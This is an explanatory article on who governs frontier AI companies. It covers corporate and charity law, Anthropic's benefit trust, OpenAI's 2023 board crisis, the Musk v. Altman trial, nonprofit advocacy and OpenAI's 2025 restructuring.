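# Chief executives and nonprofit leaders in AI governance and company strategy

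## Who decides in an AI company, and who can press it from outside

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Laws on training and releasing such models are recent and differ from place to place, so the chief executives of these companies decide how much testing a product needs, what is too dangerous to sell, and what the company will do if something goes wrong. In aviation or medicine, these decisions would fall largely to a regulator. Much of the organised pressure on the chief executives comes from nonprofits that campaign, do research or go to court over AI. Few people have much influence on either side, and since 2023 they have repeatedly faced each other over who should control OpenAI, state and European law, elections, and whether AI development should slow down.

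### Executive, board and shareholder

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and other states divide power in much the same way. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. The chief executive runs it from day to day on authority that the board delegates and can withdraw. *The Delaware Way*, the state's official guide, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary decisions. Shareholders elect the directors and can normally remove them by majority vote, with or without a reason, but they do not run the business. Open Casebook, a law-school text, stresses this last point because many people assume the opposite.

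Judges mostly keep out. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess directors who have no conflict of interest and who acted carefully and in good faith, even if the decision turned out badly. (Directors also have an oversight duty, to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to act on its warnings.)

On paper, shareholders choose the board and the board chooses the chief executive. But when the chief executive is also a controlling shareholder, the directors supervise the person who decides whether they keep their seats. Delaware law treats shareholders as controlling if they have a majority of the votes for directors, the right to pick most of the board, or a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to wield equivalent power.

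Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have each held voting control of a frontier developer. xAI belongs to SpaceX, where Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the company listed its shares in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He was also its chief executive, chief technical officer and chair (Fortune, 2026). At Meta, Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the stock, according to a shareholder resolution, PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. At Meta's 2026 shareholder meeting, a proposal on oversight of the company's use of data for AI got 10.2% of the votes and one on the unequal share classes got 26.5%, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. The share-class proposal failed even though, if Zuckerberg voted against it, about two thirds of the other votes must have been in favour.

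### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm.

The difference is clearest when control of a company changes hands. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must then seek the best price for shareholders. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held, for the first time in a written decision, that this duty does not apply to directors of a public benefit corporation. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, had accepted a deal that could raise two creditors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%.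 Other shareholders sued and lost. The directors had no conflict of interest and had informed themselves, which was nearly all the court required of a public benefit corporation's directors.

The form therefore gives directors discretion but gives almost nobody else a way to challenge how they use it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* states that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $111.50 opening price on Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, that was about 18,000 shares. An investment fund could easily hold that many, but someone who was harmed by a model and owns no stock has no claim under this provision. The company must report on its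 public purpose every two years, but only to its shareholders.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public. To address this, the company created the trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds a single special share that carries no economic rights but lets it elect four of the seven directors. It can change the board but, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

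### What a controlling charity changes

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the commercial company when the present structure took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. Yet the Foundation alone appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. As at Meta, voting power doesn't match financial stake, but at OpenAI that power belongs to an institution with a mission and no owners.

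The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions before allowing this structure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions that bear on refusal. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, which is stricter than the balancing the law generally requires of public benefit corporations. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A state attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, so an elected official has standing to complain.

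How much the charity controls is in dispute. At the outset, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has appeared since. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, reports court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The campaign also found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee, but he is only an observer on the company's board.

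### The nonprofit groups

"Nonprofit" describes a legal form, and organisations with opposed aims share it.

One cluster of organizations formed around catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or escapes human control. It includes the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks leads, and Encode, which Sneha Revanur started when she was a student. Alliance for Secure AI Action, led by executive director Brendan Steinhauser, is newer.

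Consumer and labour groups such as Public Citizen were challenging corporate power before they took up AI. Common Sense Media, founded by Jim Steyer, focuses on children. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation that Liz Shuler has led since 2021, focuses on jobs and workplace surveillance. The AI Now Institute, with Amba Kak as co-executive director, does research with similar concerns, and Jeff Hauser's Revolving Door Project tracks business influence on government.

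Digital rights groups approach AI through concerns about privacy, free expression and unfair automated decisions. Two long-established groups are the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Cindy Cohn began to lead in 2015, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which Alexandra Reeve Givens took over in 2020. A bill that a catastrophic-risk group welcomes can look to digital rights groups like a threat to open software.

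The industry also funds associations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, though it did not plan to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Chris Meserole became its first executive director. Build American AI, led by Nathan Leamer, is more openly political. It has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC, a type of group that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates.

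Some people move between AI companies, nonprofits and government. Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit research centre and advised the US government on testing models before joining the Foundation's board.

### Means of influence

Chief executives can count on an audience when they publish proposals. In April 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI released a blueprint for regulating AI and softening its economic effects, which included tax reform and a four-day working week. Anthropic's proposals have leaned towards transparency, export controls and government testing of models. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* criticised such proposals, arguing that companies can suggest sweeping changes that Congress is unlikely to adopt and still claim to have warned it.

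Executives also testify before Congress. In May 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license powerful models. Executives often meet lawmakers privately too, and Chalfant (2026), in *AI titans influencing regulation*, called them fixtures on Capitol Hill. They also hire lobbyists. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of that year. In the same quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, according to filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Election spending is in addition to these lobbying totals.

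Outsiders have no equivalent of an AI company's power to train, release or withhold a model. When OpenAI's Astra neared the company's threshold for critical hacking ability in 2026, OpenAI paused some of the training and testing, and it didn't need anyone's vote to pause or resume the work.

Nonprofit leaders mostly have to get others to use their powers. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill by bringing a text to a legislator and organising support for it. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, the state's 2025 law on safety disclosures by frontier developers. Groups also petition attorneys general, as Not For Private Gain did over OpenAI, and file lawsuits. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations has accused Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Other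 groups circulate open letters, the most famous being the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. The institute also grades companies publicly in its AI Safety Index, though the only penalty for a bad grade is embarrassment.

### Capture, and the worry behind it

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. It need not involve corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual reasons for expecting it in AI: the technology moves fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials who know they don't understand the subject seek advice from people with a stake in the answer.

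Hauser concludes that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Leamer calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to write rules without working closely with the people who build AI. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the problem is that government often lacks the expertise even to ask the right questions. His diagnosis seems the most useful of the three because it explains how the other two can both be right. Officials who cannot check what a company tells them depend on it more and have less reason to trust it.

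Regulatory capture by AI companies is easier to suspect than to demonstrate. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. It found that business comments contained less evidence than others of equal length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators by burying them in technical material. But the comments reveal little about private meetings, and a company with good access may not need to cite evidence in public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts capture on historical grounds, arguing that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of lobbying for new ones to shut out rivals. Even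 a rule that a company likes does not by itself prove capture, since the company may have asked for something sensible.

### Promises, laws and five questions

Much of the dispute is over what kind of document a promise is written in. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the company to keep. Six companies made such promises at the White House on 29 September 2026, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

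OpenAI has both its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and a narrower Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to satisfy California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain notes that breaching the second framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's SB 53. A US federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, known as federal preemption, could remove those penalties even if the framework stayed the same.

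Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a hard test for claims of control: a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. Few episodes in AI governance would pass it whole. Five plainer questions, put to each episode in turn, make them comparable:

1. **Who acted?** A person or a body with a name, since "the industry" cannot sign anything.
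2. **By what means?** An essay and a lawsuit may make the same demand, but only the lawsuit obliges a company to respond.
3. **Who could refuse?** This covers a board, a controlling shareholder, a governor or a court, whether or not they did refuse.
4. **What changed in writing?** A charter, a statute, a contract or a company policy, each of which is harder or easier to undo.
5. **Who enforces it?** Possibly an attorney general, possibly a shareholder with $2 million of stock, and quite often nobody outside the company.

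## OpenAI's board fires its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who removed him were giving up their seats. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but people with no vote on the board got the decision reversed.

### A board without shareholders

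OpenAI's commercial business was then a subsidiary of a charity, OpenAI, Inc., whose directors governed the whole organisation. Investors had bought a financial interest in the subsidiary, but this gave them no vote on who sat on the charity's board. Nobody else outside the board could vote the directors out either, because the charity had no shareholders and its directors chose their own successors.

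David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified to a jury that the directors of such a charity owe care and loyalty to its mission, and may properly dismiss the chief executive if they decide he isn't advancing it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was president and chair of the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None held equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) said when it announced the dismissal. The independent directors were only half the board, so they needed Sutskever's vote to outvote Altman and Brockman.

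McCauley, who joined in 2018, testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed.

### Five days

In its public explanation, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

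Microsoft, which supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models, at first accepted the change, saying it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien, 2023). But Murati moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

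Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too, as Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* notes, and later said he regretted his part in the firing.

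The two sides reached an agreement on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but without a board seat, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. In OpenAI's announcement of the new board, Altman told staff that the company had not lost any employees.

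Altman later testified that the outgoing directors had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. But he had set conditions for coming back. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, reports that they included removing the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

### The directors' account and the lawyers' review

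Much of the detail about the board's reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued the company and its leaders. Several people involved in the firing testified.

Toner said the dismissal resulted from a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than any single act, according to AP (2026). The process began when Sutskever approached her with worries he had been thinking about for about a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. In court, Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo that described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of pitting executives against one another. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we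 could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Some complaints were about products. Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication over that release. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, which is reason for some caution about her account.

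In the most serious testimony about safety, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that this was false, and that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman was telling the truth at the time, she said no. Toner had said in a 2024 podcast that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which left them unable to judge how well those processes worked.

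Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to them or misled them. Altman said he did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reports.

OpenAI's new board had commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to produce its own account in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. It found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous directors had led to the dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The firm found that the directors had acted within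 their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in haste and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns.

The two accounts are mostly compatible on safety. The directors testified that they couldn't rely on Altman's word, which they needed to do on subjects that included safety reviews. They did not say they fired him because a product was dangerous. WilmerHale could have accepted all of this testimony and still found that concern about product safety had not prompted the decision.

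But the difference in emphasis matters, because anyone who had read only the summary would take the affair for a personal falling-out. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying, gave the jury a way to see it as a matter of safety. Molo alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that if this was true, a board whose mission includes safety could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

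The board announced that the dismissal followed a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that there had been no full inquiry. WilmerHale nevertheless concluded that the announcement accurately described the board's decision and its reasons.

The summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. A "breakdown in trust" can be either side's fault. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the old board "acted in good faith", but that describes the directors' motives, not whether they were right. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers examined the episode that Murati described. The committee that oversaw the lawyers consisted of Taylor and Summers, who both owed their board seats to the deal that brought Altman back.

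After the review, Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors from outside the company were appointed. The board also adopted governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new committees and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. It could change any of these on its own and was responsible for enforcing them. State officials did not attach conditions that they could enforce until the restructuring of 2025. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she had worried the directors appointed after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

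### What the court decided

Musk claimed in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had turned a charity to which he gave $38 million into a business that enriched insiders. He wanted Altman removed and $150 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). Although the suit was not over the firing, his lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's integrity and to argue that the nonprofit board did not really control the company.

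On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains the dispute over dates. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed in August 2024. He argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that its for-profit arm dated from 2019. The verdict form put the question of timing first, and after finding the claims late the jurors had no reason to consider the merits.

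The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether the directors had good reason to fire Altman. The witnesses testified about him under oath, but no court has assessed that testimony.

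Molo said that Musk would appeal, but a party normally has to wait for a final judgment on all claims, and antitrust claims in the same case are still open. On 19 May Musk's side asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had decided. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account that follows the court record into August 2026, reports that she had not yet done so and that Musk had filed no notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the dispute, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. Musk's company xAI filed an appeal against OpenAI that month in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

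### Why the legal power failed

Molo played the jury a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work". Altman called this a governance failure.

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they could not make employees stay. Many employees held interests in the for-profit subsidiary, and in November 2023 they were expecting to sell some of them to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that press reports said valued the company at about $86 billion. Firing Altman put that sale in doubt. The independent directors did not share this financial risk, because OpenAI had kept them free of equity so that they could stand up to investors.

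Money probably doesn't explain the whole revolt. Murati thought Altman had undermined her and was at times deceptive, yet she wanted him to stay because she feared "the company completely blowing up". She worried that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or xAI. Such a fear reinforces itself, as in a bank run, because an employee who expects most colleagues to leave has little reason to stay, whatever they think of the chief executive.

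Microsoft offered jobs to all the OpenAI staff who were threatening to leave. It had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and provided the computing power needed to build its models. Researchers could expect to have that computing power at Microsoft, whereas a new start-up would have had to find its own. Nadella testified that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from falling apart and to protect Microsoft's investment. That may well be true, but the offer also made the staff's threat believable. Microsoft had no seat on the board at the time, yet ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* describes Nadella as instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new directors.

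The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. They lost the support of two successive interim chief executives whom they had picked and who had asked them for better reasons. They did not publish a damning memo they had from the company's chief scientist, perhaps to protect executives who would have to work under Altman if he returned. But employees deciding whether to sign the letter had little information beyond one phrase about candour.

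The directors could legally have refused to give way, since they owed investors nothing. But if the staff had carried out their threat to move to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same kind of models there, where the charity had no authority over them. The duty to the mission that had justified firing the chief executive was therefore also a reason to settle.

### Poor grounds or poor preparation

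A simpler explanation is that the board had the right to fire Altman but handled it badly. There is strong evidence that it prepared poorly. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. They chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back, and Sutskever, whose vote they needed, changed sides within days.

The case that the directors had poor grounds is weaker. Four people who had worked closely with Altman, two of them senior executives, testified that he had misled them. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not mandate removal, but a board doesn't have to wait until it has no other choice. However, Altman denies the charge, a competitor's lawyers drew out the testimony, and Murati, who knew the company's daily business better than any outside director, believed some of the most serious claims against him and still wanted him to stay.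 On this evidence, the directors had good reason to distrust Altman, but it is much more doubtful that they had good reason to remove him that Friday, before hearing his side.

Microsoft backed Murati at first, which suggests that the board's defeat was not certain from the start. The directors might have held on if they had prepared an explanation for the staff and had a successor who knew the evidence and accepted it. But they could hardly have been sure of Microsoft's support without telling it in advance, and that would have risked giving Altman time to organise against them. Having to clear the dismissal of a chief executive with its largest investor would also have cost the board much of the independence that OpenAI's structure was supposed to give it.

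## Nonprofit groups and the restructuring of OpenAI

In December 2024, a little over a year after the board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business. The commercial subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run its own operations. The charity would hold shares in it and hire staff to work on health care, education and science, but would have no say in how OpenAI built AI.

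The charity also stood to lose its right to any profit above the caps that OpenAI had kept since 2019 on what investors and employees could earn. The proposal did not mention the caps, and in May 2025 OpenAI made clear that it would remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports that the charity would get a stake of about $30 billion, which was 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation.

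OpenAI wanted the change because its structure deterred investors. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. SoftBank could invest less if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). A state official could therefore reduce OpenAI's funding by keeping the plan under review past that deadline.

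### The law of charitable assets

A charity's directors may sell its property, but they must get fair value and spend the proceeds on the charity's purpose. On 6 December 2024 Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general of California, reminded OpenAI that its articles of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to its charitable purpose. He asked how it planned to move assets out of the charity and what they were worth, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

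The charity's most unusual asset was its control of a company building advanced AI. That control included the power to stop a dangerous model, and fair compensation for losing it is much harder to calculate than the price of a block of shares. Spending that compensation on schools and hospitals would also not obviously serve a mission about safe AI.

Delaware and California both had a claim to supervise the restructuring, because OpenAI's charity was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Jennings worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about reports linking chatbots to suicides, as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* describes. They could raise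 product safety, which charity law does not normally cover, because OpenAI's charitable mission was to benefit humanity.

Campaigners needed these officials because members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose. Musk had asked California for permission to sue in the state's name, and Bonta's office refused.

### Two campaigns with different aims

The Not For Private Gain campaign grew out of nonprofit groups concerned about catastrophic risk. Its organisers were Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Former OpenAI employees and outside academics, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, signed its open letter of April 2025. The campaign's main aim was to keep the charity in control of the business, because a charity has to put its mission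 first and an attorney general can step in if it doesn't.

EyesOnOpenAI drew on Californian labour, philanthropic and community groups. On 9 April 2025, a coalition of more than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta. It was led by LatinoProsperity, then headed by Orson Aguilar, and the San Francisco Foundation, then headed by Fred Blackwell. The coalition argued that all of OpenAI's assets were already legally held in trust for the public, that OpenAI had failed to protect them, and that it was breaking the terms of its federal tax exemption by enriching investors and staff. As precedent, the coalition cited the action states took in the 1990s over nonprofit health providers that became businesses. It asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, have the assets properly valued and give them to charities independent of OpenAI.

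The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* puts the assets at stake at more than $300 billion. That was roughly the value of the whole company, so the figure leaves nothing for the investors who had put in billions.

The two sets of demands conflicted. If Bonta had moved the assets of OpenAI's charity to other organisations, as EyesOnOpenAI asked, the charity would have lost the control that Not For Private Gain wanted it to keep.

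### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May 2025, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*. Much of their argument was about the cost of competing. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 had two years earlier, and donations could not pay for that. By 2025 xAI had raised more than $12 billion, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. Many investors had turned OpenAI down because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, the most powerful AI would belong to companies with no charitable mission.

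They also denied that OpenAI had misused any charitable assets. The charity's property was mainly its financial interests in the subsidiary. It had acquired some of these in 2019 in exchange for other assets, at a value that an independent appraiser supported, and it still held them. Without a share in the company's success, staff would work elsewhere. Charities can own businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company behind the Firefox browser. The health cases of the 1990s rested on statutes that covered only health providers.

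The petitioners had written that OpenAI meant to eliminate the charity's control over its core work. The lawyers called this "just not true", which was correct by the time they replied, because OpenAI had announced on 5 May that the charity would keep control. But that announcement came almost four weeks after the petition, which had described the December plan fairly accurately. The lawyers gave no figure for the stake the charity would receive, which left the question of fair value open.

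The campaigns probably contributed to the reversal, but it is hard to say how much. Both states had started asking questions before April 2025, and the Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI credited talks with both offices and with civic leaders. It may also have wanted to guard against a hostile takeover. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets in February, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the charity special voting rights to fend one off.

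### The subpoenas

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Musk and other powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" and that the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors. Competitors did want to stop the restructuring. Meta had urged Bonta in December 2024 to block it, as KPBS notes, and Musk was suing, but the petitioners could share that aim without taking money from either.

Later in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofit groups as part of the Musk lawsuit, including Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog run by Tyler Johnston. Organisations from both campaigns received subpoenas.

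That October, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. He said it called for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. It also called for documents about SB 53, the California safety bill. Johnston said OpenAI had asked him for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

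Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit, so it was reasonable to ask who funded the critics and whether they were coordinating with him. Calvin and Johnston both said their groups had no funding from Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led work on mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon could fairly ask whether Musk was backing a group that had taken Musk's side in court, but a request limited to Musk's payments to the group and his contacts with it would have answered that. Messages to legislators about a safety bill have little bearing on who paid for a campaign about charity law, and a group with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer even to object to a request.

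Public records cannot settle who funds these groups, because American charities publish their accounts but can usually omit their donors' names. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but its largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The San Francisco Foundation makes grants itself. OpenAI also funds nonprofits, and in September 2025 it announced a $50 million fund for them. It had earlier asked each of the EyesOnOpenAI petitioners how its charity could help communities.

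### What the attorneys general obtained

In late October 2025, Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. In the table, the May column is based on OpenAI's letter, and the other two are based on the comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | December 2024 proposal | May 2025 reversal | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's stake | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | "Significant", with no figure | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
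| Who appoints the company's directors | Shareholders, with the charity in a minority | The charity alone | The charity alone, though other shareholders can remove some |
| What directors weigh on safety | At best, the mission against profit | The mission, people affected and shareholders | The mission only |
| Safety and Security Committee | No safety role for the charity | Not mentioned | Stays with the charity and can halt a release |

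The charity's stake grew, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the charity gained overall, because the company has not published the details of the old profit caps needed to value what the charity gave up. The charity receives the extra shares only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this condition gives the charity a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

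The mission-only rule applies to everything the committee does, but directors may also consider profit on other subjects. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, since a company can significantly affect public safety by opposing a law.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the charity's board and can attend meetings of the company's board, but can't vote there. The settlement requires the committee's powers to match its earlier practice, which an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently describes. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly what authority the committee has while a model is still in training.

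Under its old structure, OpenAI reserved artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, for the charity to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded such systems, so the charity could in principle have kept them off the market. The settlement does not give the charity that power. It did require the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to building such a system first, and to help it instead. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

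The attorneys general also gained a continuing role. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with their offices every quarter, and members of the charity's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the charity's rights, and pay for experts to help the states assess it.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Not For Private Gain, which had won much of what it wanted on safety, considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. EyesOnOpenAI had asked for the assets to be moved out of OpenAI's control, but OpenAI kept them.

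### Two boards, nearly the same people

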